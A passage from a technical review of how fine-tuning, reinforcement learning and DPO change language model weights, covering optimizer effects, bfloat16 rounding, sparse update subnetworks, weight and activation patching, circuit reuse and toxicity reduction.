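| Optimizer | Adapts the step to each weight | Weights changed | Average score |
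|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | yes | 8.7% | 69.5 |
| RMSProp (AdamW without momentum) | yes | 13.5% | 71.1 |
| Plain gradient descent with momentum | no | 0.01% | 67.3 |
| Plain gradient descent | no | 0.01% | 70.0 |

The two adaptive optimizers changed roughly a thousand times as many weights as the other two, with similar scores. A model can therefore reach a similar score without most of the visible changes that AdamW makes. Reverting those changes in the AdamW model could still lower its score, because the two kinds of training may reach the same score in different ways. The result fits the earlier finding that sparse grafts often failed in models trained with AdamW.

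### Gradients that add up and gradients that cancel

A weight's total change is the sum of its steps. If every step goes the same way, the total grows in proportion to the number of steps $T$. If the direction is random each time, the steps mostly cancel and the total grows only with $\sqrt{T}$. After 400 steps of equal size, a weight that always steps the same way has moved 400 step lengths, while one that steps randomly has typically moved about 20.

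This partly supports the size view. When a gradient keeps its sign, moving the weight keeps helping, so a useful weight tends to travel further than a useless one. But random drift still leaves the useless weight 20 steps from where it started. A weight that training pushes the right way 52.5 percent of the time and the wrong way 47.5 percent also makes 20 steps of useful progress, no more than its typical random drift. Nobody could distinguish these two weights by the weight difference alone.

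How much this matters depends on the kind of training. *Not How Many, But Which* compared supervised fine-tuning with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against other answers to the same prompt. In three Qwen2.5 models, gradients from different steps of supervised fine-tuning had an average cosine similarity between 0.61 and 0.85. Under GRPO, the average was between −0.03 and 0.04. *Do We Need Adam?* measured the cosine similarity between each new gradient and the accumulated momentum and found a similar difference, with 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning.

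Random drift probably makes up a larger share of the weight difference after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. This fits the earlier suggestion that drift explains the flat profile of change in Zheng and colleagues' coding models.

### Different weights, same function

Some weight changes have no effect at all. Recent language models mostly use gated MLPs, in which each neuron $n$ has three lists of weights: $a_n$ from the gate matrix, $u_n$ from the up-projection and $d_n$ from the down-projection. The MLP's output is

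$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_n d_n\; \phi(a_n^\top x)\; (u_n^\top x),$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Doubling $u_n$ and halving $d_n$ leaves every term the same. In the simplest case of one input and one output, an up-projection weight might go from 0.02 to 0.04 and its down-projection partner from 0.02 to 0.01. Both weights have changed a lot and the model behaves exactly as before. Doing this to every neuron would give a relative change of 100 percent in one matrix and 50 percent in the other. The GPT-3 adapter described earlier, which did change the model's behavior, had a relative change of 11 percent.

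Attention has a similar freedom. One can rotate what a head's value matrix produces and undo the rotation in its output matrix.

Ordinary training wouldn't double a whole matrix like this. A pure rescaling doesn't change the loss, so the gradient has no component in that direction and plain gradient descent hardly moves along it. But Adam adjusts each weight's step separately, so its steps can have such a component, and so can AdamW's weight decay. Experiments would have to measure how much of a typical weight difference is rescaling of this kind.

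Rescaling also affects how much later training changes each matrix. Doubling a base model's up-projections and halving its down-projections leaves its answers the same, but halves the up-projection gradients and doubles the down-projection gradients. A step of plain gradient descent then changes the up-projections half as much as before and the down-projections twice as much. Someone comparing matrices by how much they changed could therefore reach opposite conclusions about two base models that give the same answers.

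A measure that stays the same under rescaling avoids this problem. In *Pay Attention to Small Weights*, Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) rank the neurons of a simple network by the product of the sizes of their incoming and outgoing weights. Doubling the incoming weights and halving the outgoing ones leaves that product unchanged. Measuring what the model does avoids the problem directly.

### Why late layers often change more

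In several layer studies discussed earlier, the layers near the output changed most. A common explanation is that these layers are closest to the loss and receive the largest gradients. Billa (2026), in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, tested this in 240 training runs on 15 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters.

Billa measured changes in the models' internal states, not their weights. He ran 290 short texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and compared the states at seven depths, ignoring differences that a rotation could remove. In 189 of 190 ordinary runs, the change increased toward the output. Some increase is unsurprising, because whatever an early layer adds to the residual stream carries into later layers.

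The more informative runs evened out the weight changes. After every optimizer step, Billa rescaled each layer's update so that

$$\frac{\|\Delta W_\ell\|}{\|W_\ell\|} = 0.001$$

in every layer $\ell$, keeping its direction. If larger weight changes in late layers were the whole explanation, the states should then have changed about equally at all depths. The table gives the slope of the change with depth for small models that continued to train on next-word prediction, where a positive slope means more change near the output.

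| Model | How attention and MLP connect | Ordinary training | Equal relative steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | one after the other | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125M | one after the other | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| CodeGen-350M | side by side | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| Pythia-160M | side by side | 0.131 | 0.000 |

The slope became steeper in the models whose attention feeds into the MLP, but shrank or vanished in those where the two work in parallel. This pattern did not hold in larger models, where equal steps gave a slope of 0.265 in Pythia-1.4B and 0.099 in OPT-1.3B. Results also varied with the training objective, and the slope was negative in some cases. Billa concludes that the rise toward the output has several causes, whose importance depends on the architecture, the objective and the model's size.

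Billa trained with AdamW, which evens out differences in gradient size. Larger gradients in late layers would therefore not necessarily produce larger weight changes there, but gradients that were more consistent from step to step could.

Equal relative changes in the weights can produce very unequal changes in a model's internal states. Large changes in the states are also an uncertain guide to which layers are worth training. Billa compared LoRA adapters in the layers whose states had changed most with adapters in the same number of random layers, keeping the number of trainable weights equal. In a Mamba model, the most-changed layers gave a lower loss in five of six comparisons. In BERT the results were mixed, and on masked-word prediction the most-changed layers did worse, with a loss of 2.44 against 2.31 for the random layers. Smaller adapters in every layer usually did better than either.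 None of these runs used instruction data or reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether depth has the same effect in the post-training of chat models.

### Changes too small to store

The number format also affects how far a weight moves. Developers usually run models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two to three significant digits. The gap between neighboring values grows with the size of the number. As a rule of thumb, rounding erases an update smaller than about $|w|/256$ (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026, *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*).

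Training software often keeps a second copy of the weights in the more precise float32 format. It adds the updates to this copy and rounds the result to bfloat16 whenever it runs the model. Small updates can then accumulate until the rounded value jumps. With steps of size $\eta$ that all go the same way, this takes about

$$\frac{|w|}{256\,\eta}$$

steps. If each step is one millionth, a weight of 0.5 needs about 2,000 steps to show any change, a weight of 0.02 needs about 80, and a weight of 0.0002 needs one. After 1,000 identical updates, the weight of 0.5 would look untouched in the published bfloat16 file and the other two would not.

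Without the float32 copy, each small update is lost and the weight of 0.5 never moves. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) examines this in models that control robots and compares the loss of small updates to a lower learning rate. How far a weight appears to have moved therefore depends on its starting value and the training software, both unrelated to the behavior the developer wanted.

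### Does reinforcement learning train a small subnetwork?

These mechanisms affect how to interpret a finding that seemed to show which weights store what a model learns from reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, including preference methods such as direct preference optimization. Only about 5 to 30 percent of the weights had changed, compared with 85 to 94 percent after supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were in nearly every matrix of every layer, and the changes within a matrix were not confined to a few directions.

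The researchers then repeated the training from the same starting point while freezing every weight outside this subnetwork. The new models did slightly better than the fully trained ones, averaging 41.9 percent compared with 40.3 in one experiment, and 72.2 percent compared with 69.8 on competition math in another. This result goes further than grafting because it shows that the model didn't need visible changes to the other weights at any point in training, not just at the end.

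This doesn't show that these particular weights were special. A random set of the same size might have worked too, since the set can contain up to 30 percent of a model's weights. The researchers also stress that the new weights were nearly identical to those from full training, with 90.5 percent agreeing to within 0.00001 in the math experiment. But a frozen weight matches automatically if full training also left it unchanged, as it did for 77 percent of all weights in the public version of that model. If the share was similar in the experiment, only about 59 percent of the weights that full training changed agreed this closely.

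Researchers disagree mainly about why so many weights look unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) argue that most of these weights play almost no part in training. In one run, they classed 72 percent of all weights as never updated and another 8 percent as having gradients that canceled out. They say a primary cause is training on text close to what the model itself would write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own filtered answers left about 91 percent of weights unchanged, while preference training on less familiar text left only about 7 percent. Some of these comparisons use public models, so other training settings may also have differed.

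Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, dispute the claim that the gradients are zero. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared, which could not happen if the unchanged weights had no gradient. They also criticize the fixed cutoff of 0.00001. For weights smaller than about 0.002, neighboring bfloat16 values are less than 0.00001 apart, so a weight can change and still count as unchanged. With a test suited to bfloat16, they found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 percent of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6 to 19 percent for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning still changed fewer weights, but in some models it changed well over half of them.

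A weight can keep the same stored value after a training step even when its gradient is nonzero. In five models that Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) trained with GRPO, about 99 percent of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99 percent kept the same bfloat16 value. In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how many weights changed in both copies of a 30-billion-parameter model's weights between successive transfers of the model to the machines that generate its answers.

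| Format | Weights changed in one update |
|---|---|
| float32 | 99.5% |
| float16 | 2.4% |
| bfloat16 | 0.6% |
| 8-bit | 0.07% |

The updates are the same in all four formats, so the sparsity comes from rounding. *Do We Need Adam?*, which has the same first author as the 2025 subnetwork paper, also attributes the sparsity to small updates and rounding.

Over a complete run, rounding only partly explains why many weights look unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky trained for 400 steps with a learning rate of 0.000003. If every step had gone in the same direction, a weight could have moved by 0.0012, enough to show after rounding in any weight below about 0.3, which covers nearly all of them. With random directions, it would typically have moved by only 0.00006, enough to show in weights below about 0.015. Typical weights in these models are roughly that size, so many would still look unchanged.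 Rounding hides many changes because noisy gradients cancel and keep those changes small. This fits Zhu and colleagues' objection that rounding cannot be the only cause, since the training software accumulates the updates in float32.

### Model geometry or small weights?

Zhu and colleagues argue that the structure of the pretrained model steers the changes. They say each step of reinforcement learning can shift the model's output probabilities only slightly, which favors moving the weights in directions that have little effect on the model's behavior. Rounding then makes this preference look like sparsity. Miahi and Belilovsky attribute the sparsity mainly to rounding and low learning rates. The two accounts overlap, and it is still unclear whether the pretrained model's structure determines *which* weights change after accounting for the weights' size.

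Zhu and colleagues first present evidence about "principal weights", which are found by keeping only the strongest singular-value components of a matrix and picking the largest entries of the result. Reinforcement learning changed these weights less often than chance would predict and the smallest weights more often. The rounding threshold directly predicts the more frequent changes to the smallest weights. It also partly predicts the less frequent changes to principal weights, because they tend to be large and a large weight needs a larger update to change its stored value.

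A second experiment changed a model's weights without changing the function they compute. The researchers rotated the value and output matrices in one layer of a 4-billion-parameter model, and rotated and permuted the heads in another. They then trained the model and checked whether the changes fell on the same positions as in an unmodified run. The overlap dropped to chance in the two altered layers and stayed high in the others. Zhu and colleagues take this as causal evidence for their geometric explanation. But a permutation moves a head's weights to new positions, so the overlap would drop even if training changed the same heads as before. A rotation mixes large and small weights, so rounding would then hide changes in different places. The rounding account therefore also predicts the drop in overlap. The experiment does show that a list of changed positions depends on an arbitrary choice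 of coordinates.

Their strongest evidence comes from experiments that trained only some of the weights. Training only the weights that were small or not principal, about 70 percent of the total, closely tracked full training. Training only the principal half gave the slowest progress of any set they tried. Large weights evidently contribute less to this kind of training, though rounding could again be part of the reason, since it keeps most of their updates from reaching the version of the model that runs.

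Small weights also seem to move more for reasons other than rounding. Zhou, Jacobs and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and an image classifier and found that the weights with large gradients tended to be small. One could test whether rounding explains the pattern by comparing the float32 changes of weights that started at about the same size. If principal weights still moved less than others, rounding could not be the reason.

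All runs from one base model begin with the same small weights, so their visible changes would overlap more than chance even if the models learned unrelated things. In Mukherjee and colleagues' 2025 experiments, two runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60 percent of their changed positions, compared with 37 percent expected by chance. They suggest that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork, but the shared starting weights could also contribute to the overlap. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates of two reinforcement-learning models were nearly orthogonal in every layer, as Kshirsagar did with two chess models, so two runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated directions.

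The training also doesn't seem to need sparsity. Zhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shenfeld and colleagues in which storing the weights in float32 removed most of the sparsity without improving performance. The 5 to 30 percent of weights that look changed are therefore a poor candidate for where a behavior is located, and are in large part the weights that started out small.

### Choosing which weights may move

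A better way to separate movement from usefulness is to decide in advance which weights can move. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering start with a LoRA adapter $BA$, freeze $A$, and train only a small number of the entries in $B$. Before training, they pick these entries either at random or by one of two scores based on gradients from a few dozen examples. The first score is the absolute value of an entry's average gradient, which is high when most examples push the entry in the same direction. The second is the average of its squared gradients. Scoring takes less than ten seconds.

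The table gives accuracy in percent, with entries chosen by the first score. For the smallest model under GRPO, training could change 10,000 of the adapter's roughly 20 million entries. In the other rows, it could change 50,000.

| Training and test | Before | Random entries | Chosen entries | Full LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-1.5B, grade-school math | 9.5 | 9.8 | 64.2 | 62.8 |
| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, grade-school math | 79.3 | 79.6 | 85.2 | 87.6 |
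| GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, competition math | 53.6 | 55.2 | 74.8 | 74.6 |
| GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, competition math | 43.6 | 50.2 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Supervised, Qwen2.5-1.5B, seven tests | 53.0 | 61.6 | 61.9 | 62.4 |

Under GRPO, the Qwen base models learned almost nothing when only random adapter entries were trained, while training the same number of chosen entries matched or came close to training the full adapter. Under supervised fine-tuning, random entries worked nearly as well as chosen ones. Sehanobish and Lovering attribute the difference to how gradients accumulate. Supervised gradients point in similar directions from step to step, so they add up in almost any set of weights. GRPO gradients mostly cancel, and only a small number of weights have gradients consistent enough to learn from. In the adapters they studied, the 0.05 percent of entries with the largest gradients accounted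 for 8 to 15 percent of the squared gradient, at least 160 times the share of a random set of the same size.

The rule has exceptions. Random entries worked almost as well as chosen ones for the Llama model on competition math. On a hard science exam after supervised fine-tuning, one scoring method did 2 points better than random entries and the other did 10 points worse. The jump from 9.5 to 64.2 percent may also be partly due to answer format, since the instruction-tuned version of the same model solves 66 percent of such problems before any further training.

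The random and chosen entries discussed earlier moved by roughly similar amounts. The chosen ones moved 1.4 to 2.1 times as far, which is two to four times the squared change, so size was not completely irrelevant. But that difference is far too small to explain why the chosen entries improved the model by 55 points and the random ones by 0.3, unless the effect of a change grows very steeply with its size.

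This experiment tests what a restricted set of weights can learn, but full training might distribute the behavior differently. Sehanobish and Lovering therefore also set entries of $B$ to zero in fully trained adapters. In all four cases, zeroing the entries with the highest squared-gradient scores reduced accuracy faster than zeroing random ones, with a peak effect of 12.2 points in a model that had gained about 21. So gradients from before training help predict which changes a fully trained adapter depends on. Zeroing the same entries in order of how far they had moved would directly test the size view.

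### Gradients are a poor guide to whole layers

If gradients can identify useful weights, they might also help identify which layers would benefit from larger adapters. Sawant (2026) tested this in *When Gradient Importance Lies* on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained with GRPO. Sawant measured the average gradient size in each layer's adapter, then gave layers with larger gradients a higher rank, keeping the total number of trainable weights the same.

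| Adapter ranks | Accuracy on grade-school math |
|---|---|
| No adapter | 66.0% |
| 32 in every layer | 74.5% |
| 20 to 40, following the gradients | 70.0% |
| 16 to 48, assigned at random | 67.5% |

Following the gradients gave a worse result than treating all layers alike. The evidence that it does harm is weak, because Sawant trained each version once and tested it on 200 problems, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The safer conclusion is that the method brought no visible gain in a setting where the same idea was supposed to help.

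The gradient measurements are more convincing. When Sawant assigned the ranks at random, a layer's rank correlated at 0.97 with its share of the gradient during training. Layer 1's share rose from 3.1 to 4.2 percent after it received a high rank, and layer 10's fell from 3.9 to 2.9 percent after it received a low one. A large gradient in a layer was therefore partly a result of the adapter's design. The same pattern appeared among matrices of a single type and size, so it doesn't come only from adding up more weights in the larger adapters.

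This need not contradict the success of choosing individual weights. When all layers had equal rank, the largest average gradient of any layer was only 2.2 times the smallest, so favoring some layers could gain little. Individual entries within an adapter differ much more, but summing over a layer hides those differences, as does measuring the layer's total weight change.

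## Is the behavior carried out by changed weights or by older ones?

Most of the experiments so far tested which weight changes make a fine-tuned model behave differently from its base model. How the fine-tuned model produces the behavior is a separate question, because it may rely heavily on pretrained weights that fine-tuning hardly changed.

A made-up model with two weights shows how this can happen. An early weight $e$ sets how strongly the model represents a request for capital letters. A late weight $l$ stands for the computation that turns this signal into capitals. The model learned that computation in pretraining, because the training text contained headlines and acronyms. The behavior score is $s = e\,l$.

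| | Early weight | Late weight |
|---|---|---|
| Value in the base model | 0 | 98 |
| Value in the fine-tuned model | 0.01 | 100 |
| Behavior recovered by grafting its change | 98% | 0% |
| Behavior lost by reverting its change | 100% | 2% |
| Behavior lost by setting the weight to zero | 100% | 100% |

The late weight changed 200 times as much as the early one, but this change is only 2 percent of its value and contributes almost nothing. The early weight's change explains the difference between the two models. Yet the fine-tuned model still needs the late weight to write capitals on request, and nearly all of that weight's value comes from pretraining. A researcher who compares the two models and one who examines how the fine-tuned model works will therefore correctly identify different weights.

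### Copying weights and copying signals

Sun and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models, with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They used six instructions from IFEval: avoid commas, add a title, divide the answer into sections, put it in quotation marks, highlight some passages, and write in capital letters.

They began by looking for an internal signal that an instruction is in force. They ran the fine-tuned model on prompts with and without the instruction and averaged the difference between its internal states, which gave a direction $v$. Adding $v$ to the base model's states made the base model follow the instruction more often, and this worked best in the middle-to-late layers. The other IFEval instructions gave directions too weak to use. At the layer that worked best, the score of a model $M$ is the similarity between its state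 $z_M$ and the direction:

$$F(M) = \text{sim}(z_M, v).$$

In weight patching, they copied the fine-tuned weights of one component $c$ into the base model, ran it on a prompt with the instruction, and measured how much of the signal came back:

$$E(c) = \frac{F(\text{base model with } c \text{ copied}) - F(\text{base model})}{F(\text{fine-tuned model}) - F(\text{base model})}.$$

This is a graft of one component, scored by the internal signal. The comparison experiment used activation patching, which leaves the base model's weights alone and copies in only the component's *output* from the fine-tuned model's run on the same prompt. That output also includes the effects of changes in earlier layers. In the two-weight model, copying the late weight's output would restore the whole behavior, while copying the weight itself restores nothing.

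The two methods picked out different components. For capital letters, activation patching mostly found attention heads in the middle layers and neurons near them, while weight patching mostly found neurons in the early layers. The lists of top-ranked components had limited overlap.

Sun and colleagues then disabled components in the fine-tuned model and restored them in the base model. Disabling a few of the mid-layer heads did great damage, but restoring them recovered little. Disabling the early neurons that weight patching found did more damage, and restoring them recovered substantially more. Neurons after the layer where the researchers measured the signal were also necessary and largely sufficient, whereas late heads restored little. The researchers conclude that early neurons create the instruction signal, mid-layer heads collect it and pass it on, and later neurons turn it into text.

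To check the link between the early neurons and the heads, they estimated which neurons' weight changes would contribute most to the input each of the top 20 heads needs. On average, about 35 percent of these neurons were also on the weight-patching list, rising to above 50 percent for the best-matching head. This overlap supports the account, but the two lists are not fully independent, because both this estimate and the fast version of weight patching multiply weight changes by gradients.

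No single early neuron accounted for the behavior, but it collapsed abruptly when a fairly small set of them was disabled. Testing neurons one at a time would have missed this effect. The sets differed between instructions. When the researchers restored 2,000 early neurons located for one instruction, the base model usually improved most on that instruction and somewhat on others.

Training seems to have mainly changed what activates these neurons, which fits the redirection view. The gate and up-projection weights determine how active a neuron is, and ranking neurons by either one alone gave much the same list as ranking them by all their weights, but ranking them by their down-projection weights did not.

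Sun and colleagues' comparison between neurons and heads is uneven because they copied all three lists of weights for a neuron but only the query and output weights for a head. They left out the key and value weights because several heads share them in many recent models. If training put part of the instruction signal into the value weights, weight patching would understate the role of heads. In the CLIP experiment discussed earlier, the value and output matrices alone recovered about half or more of the improvement.

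The neuron results also rely on the gradient estimate to choose candidates. This estimate found only about half of the top neurons in the largest model and 53 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model.

The study also contains some of the better evidence for the size view. Relative to their original size, the MLP matrices changed more than the attention matrices during instruction tuning, and the gate matrices changed especially strongly. Copying the weights of MLP neurons also restored more than copying those of any other component. Kshirsagar's chess model and the rank-1 reasoning adapter showed these two patterns separately, but here both appear in the same models. Sun and colleagues note that the size comparison is not a causal test. It also compares only types of matrices. Correlating the size of each neuron's weight change with its weight-patching score would show whether size helps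 find the right neurons among the hundreds of thousands in a model.

### Old upper layers on top of new lower ones

If older weights do the later part of the computation, a base model's upper layers should be able to use a signal from fine-tuned lower layers. Laubrock tested this by stitching the first layers of one model to the remaining layers of another.

One task was to judge whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China," are true. A score of 0 means the model's preference for "True" over "False" is unrelated to the truth, and a negative score means it tends to prefer the wrong answer. The highest possible score with this test's 300 pairs of statements is 4.15. Apertus 1.5, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, scored −0.87 before supervised fine-tuning and 4.15 after it.

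| Lower layers | Upper layers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 base | 24 fine-tuned | 4.15 |
| 12 base | 20 fine-tuned | 1.33 |
| 16 base | 16 fine-tuned | −0.94 |
| 8 fine-tuned | 24 base | 1.21 |
| 12 fine-tuned | 20 base | 4.15 |

A model with fine-tuned weights in its first 12 layers and base weights in the other 20 gave completely corrected answers. The upper 20 layers helped produce this behavior, but the changes to their weights were unnecessary for it. Giving the fine-tuned model the base model's first 8 layers did not harm its answers, so most of the important change was in layers 9 to 16. The results for OLMo 2, a 7-billion-parameter model, pointed to the same region.

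The base models already contained the information needed to judge negated statements. Laubrock trained a simple classifier on the internal state at the last position of the prompt, and it separated true from false negated statements perfectly in both models. But a classifier trained on statements without a negation labeled true negated statements false and false ones true, apparently because its output depended on whether the city and country belong together, regardless of the "not". After fine-tuning, the same kind of classifier labeled them correctly. So fine-tuning changed how the models represent negated statements, not just how they use that representation to answer.

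The correction happened in different places in the two models. Laubrock copied the fine-tuned model's internal states into the base model at selected words and layers. In OLMo 2, copying only the states at the words of the statement transferred 82 percent of the improvement at layer 12. In Apertus, this never transferred more than 23 percent, but copying the states after the statement transferred 96 percent at layer 10. This somewhat supports the many-places view, though the models also differ in their pretraining and fine-tuning data.

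Stitching can give misleading results, as another of Laubrock's tasks shows. The models had to judge whether a person or an AI had written a textbook summary, and fine-tuning lowered Apertus's score from 0.43 to −0.04. A hybrid that combined the first 8 fine-tuned layers with the base model's upper layers scored −0.50, much worse than either original model. A hybrid with only the first layer fine-tuned scored 0.73, better than either. Stitching does not disrupt every judgment, since hybrids stayed close to the original models on a set of factual statements that fine-tuning had hardly affected. But this is only partly reassuring, because the models were much better at the factual task, and a small disturbance can more easily reorder answers that are close to chance.

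Laubrock warns that a model does not necessarily compute a difference in the weights that can transfer it to another network. For instance, copying the early weight in the two-weight example transfers almost the entire behavior, but that weight only supplies a signal, which the late weight turns into capitals.

### The same circuit before and after training

Earlier research on this question mostly studied circuits. A circuit is a set of components and connections that is enough to produce a behavior. In 2023, Jain, Kirk and colleagues published one of the first such studies of fine-tuning, using controlled experiments on transformers compiled from programs. Their main finding was that fine-tuning rarely alters the abilities a model already has. *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024) summarizes their explanation as a "wrapper" of small, task-specific changes in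 the later layers around abilities that stay in place.

At about the same time, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, looked for the same pattern in an ordinary language model. They told Llama-7B which objects were in seven labeled boxes and asked what one box contained. By replacing signals along individual paths through the model, they identified 72 attention heads that handle the task. These heads matched the full model's accuracy even when the researchers replaced every other head's output with its average. Some of the 72 heads first find the position of the right object in the text, and a last group, the "value fetchers", then retrieves the object at that position.

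The researchers kept the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model. Two of these versions were fine-tuned only on arithmetic, which somehow also made them better at keeping track of boxes.

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy, 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | – | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
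| FLoat-7B | arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of heads achieved at most 1 percent. In the arithmetic models, the old circuit accounted for 88 to 89 percent of the full accuracy. Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning strengthens an existing mechanism instead of building a new one.

That percentage overstates how much of the improvement the 72 heads explain, because most of the accuracy was there before fine-tuning. Of the 16 points that arithmetic training added, the 72 heads account for 7 in Goat and 6 in FLoat, or roughly 40 percent of the gain. Searching for circuits from scratch in the arithmetic models gave 175 heads in each, including most of the original ones. The added heads did the same kinds of work as the old ones, so the models still found the object by the same method but used more heads to do it.

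Prakash and colleagues also copied the outputs of heads from the arithmetic models into Llama-7B. Copying only the value fetchers' outputs raised its accuracy to that of the arithmetic models. The improvement therefore takes effect through these outputs, but the weight changes behind it could be in earlier layers, which also affect them. The value fetchers' own weights may also have changed, even though the circuit still consists of the same heads. Copying only those weights, as in weight patching, would show whether the improvement comes from them or from earlier layers.

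Reuse may also be easier to find when the base model can already do the task. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) raised this objection and chose five kinds of math problems that their base models mostly got wrong. They fine-tuned models with 1.4 to 6.7 billion parameters and used gradients to find the 5 percent of connections that mattered most at each stage of training. The components in the circuit stayed largely the same, but relative to their original number, the connections changed two to three times as much. Most of the connections that appeared or disappeared were in the middle layers.

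Part of this difference comes from how components and connections are counted. A component stays in the circuit as long as it has at least one important connection. If a head has ten important connections and training replaces nine of them, nine connections are counted as lost but no component is, even though the head now exchanges information with almost entirely different parts of the model. The high similarity of components is therefore weak evidence of reuse. Connections can also change without weight changes of a similar size, because a connection's score depends on the signals passing through it and on what later layers do with them.

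Wang and colleagues also gave larger LoRA adapters to the layers whose connections had changed most. This improved accuracy by an average of 2.46 percent over ordinary LoRA with a similar number of trainable weights. Sawant distributed the ranks by gradient size and found no similar improvement. The two studies used different models and training methods, but changes in connections may be a better guide than gradient size to which layers need larger adapters.

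A circuit can also move while the behavior stays the same. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, repeatedly removed the least important connections of a model's circuit for a task, then trained a LoRA adapter so that the remaining circuit reproduced the original model's outputs. In 30 of 32 combinations of model and task, the final circuit was smaller than the best one a standard search found in the unmodified model, by a factor of 8 on average. The same procedure without training gave larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so the reduction came from the weight changes and not just from a more careful search.

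In one task, the model had to complete a sentence with the name of the person who receives something. Earlier research had described the role of individual attention heads in this task. The condensed circuit had 24 heads, 17 of them with a known role, while a comparable circuit in the unmodified model had 61. The adapter had apparently concentrated the computation in part of the old mechanism. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim for this, but the experiment shows that weight changes can move a computation between components without visibly changing what the model does. The size of a weight difference may therefore reflect such a move and have little to do with new behavior.

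### How preference training makes a model less toxic

Reuse of older weights matters most for safety when training is supposed to remove something. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters) to make it less toxic, using direct preference optimization (DPO) on about 6,000 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

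The researchers first trained a classifier to recognize toxic comments from the model's internal states, which gave them a direction for toxicity. They then selected the 128 MLP neurons whose output weights pointed most strongly in that direction. Many of these neurons made insults and swear words more probable when active.

DPO barely changed the toxic neurons' weights. Every set of weights the researchers compared had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, and the norms differed by less than 0.00001 on average. But the neurons became less active. According to Lee and colleagues, many tiny changes across the layers add up to an offset that keeps the residual stream away from the inputs that activate these neurons. DPO bypassed the toxic mechanism rather than removing it, and the researchers could restore the toxic behavior by reactivating the neurons.

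The size view has difficulty explaining this case. The fine-tuned model behaves very differently, but none of its weights changed much, and those that most directly produce toxic words barely changed at all. Reverting those weights would presumably have little effect, even though they are central to any account of how the model produces toxic text.

Yang and colleagues, including Lee, later showed that the toxic neurons' lower activations explain only a small part of DPO's effect. They repeated the DPO training on GPT-2 medium and three larger models. Then, in each base model, they set the activations of the 256 most toxic neurons to their average values after DPO and measured how much of DPO's effect this reproduced.

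| Model | 256 most toxic neurons | All neurons that became less toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 24% | 121% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2% | 94% |
| Mistral-7B | 16% | 117% |

The last column covers neurons that push toward toxicity and became less active, and neurons that push against it and became more active. Yang and colleagues split each kind by whether the neurons' activations were positive or negative before training, which gives four groups. Setting all four groups to their values after DPO reproduced most of the effect or exceeded it.

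But the four groups don't identify a particular place in the model. Together they contain every neuron whose contribution to toxicity went down, which is 52 to 58 percent of all MLP neurons. The test leaves out the others, whose contributions went up. Including only the changes that reduce toxicity will tend to reproduce the full effect and can easily exceed it, as it did in two models. The same thing happened in the earlier made-up example, where slightly more than half of 100 million equal changes pushed toward the behavior. The useful finding is that DPO's effect is the small net result of a very large number of shifts that mostly cancel out.

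The two studies reached different conclusions about which neurons matter, but in both, the weights hardly changed. In all four of Yang and colleagues' models, the neurons' output weights had a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the originals. Neither study grafted DPO's weight changes into the base model or reverted them, so it's unclear from these studies which of the many tiny changes cause the shift. Grafting the changes in a few layers at a time would show which ones do.

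Yang and colleagues also got a similar result without changing any weights. They shifted the base model's activations by a fixed rule, according to whether each neuron pushed toward toxicity or against it. With one setting of the rule, Llama's toxicity score was 0.241, the same as with DPO, though its continuations of Wikipedia sentences overlapped less with the real text (0.196 compared with 0.221). The model can therefore produce much less toxic text with its original weights if something else controls how active its neurons are.

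### Finding important weights without a base model

Grafting and reverting need a base model, and both are blind to weights that training didn't change. Circuit analysis can find old components, but it usually takes whole heads and neurons as its units, and a single head may do several unrelated things. Parameter decomposition avoids both problems by splitting up the weights of a single model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces plus a small remainder $R$:

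$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + R.$$

The pieces have the same form as in a singular value decomposition, but there can be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns. Training selects them by their effect on the model's output, not their size.

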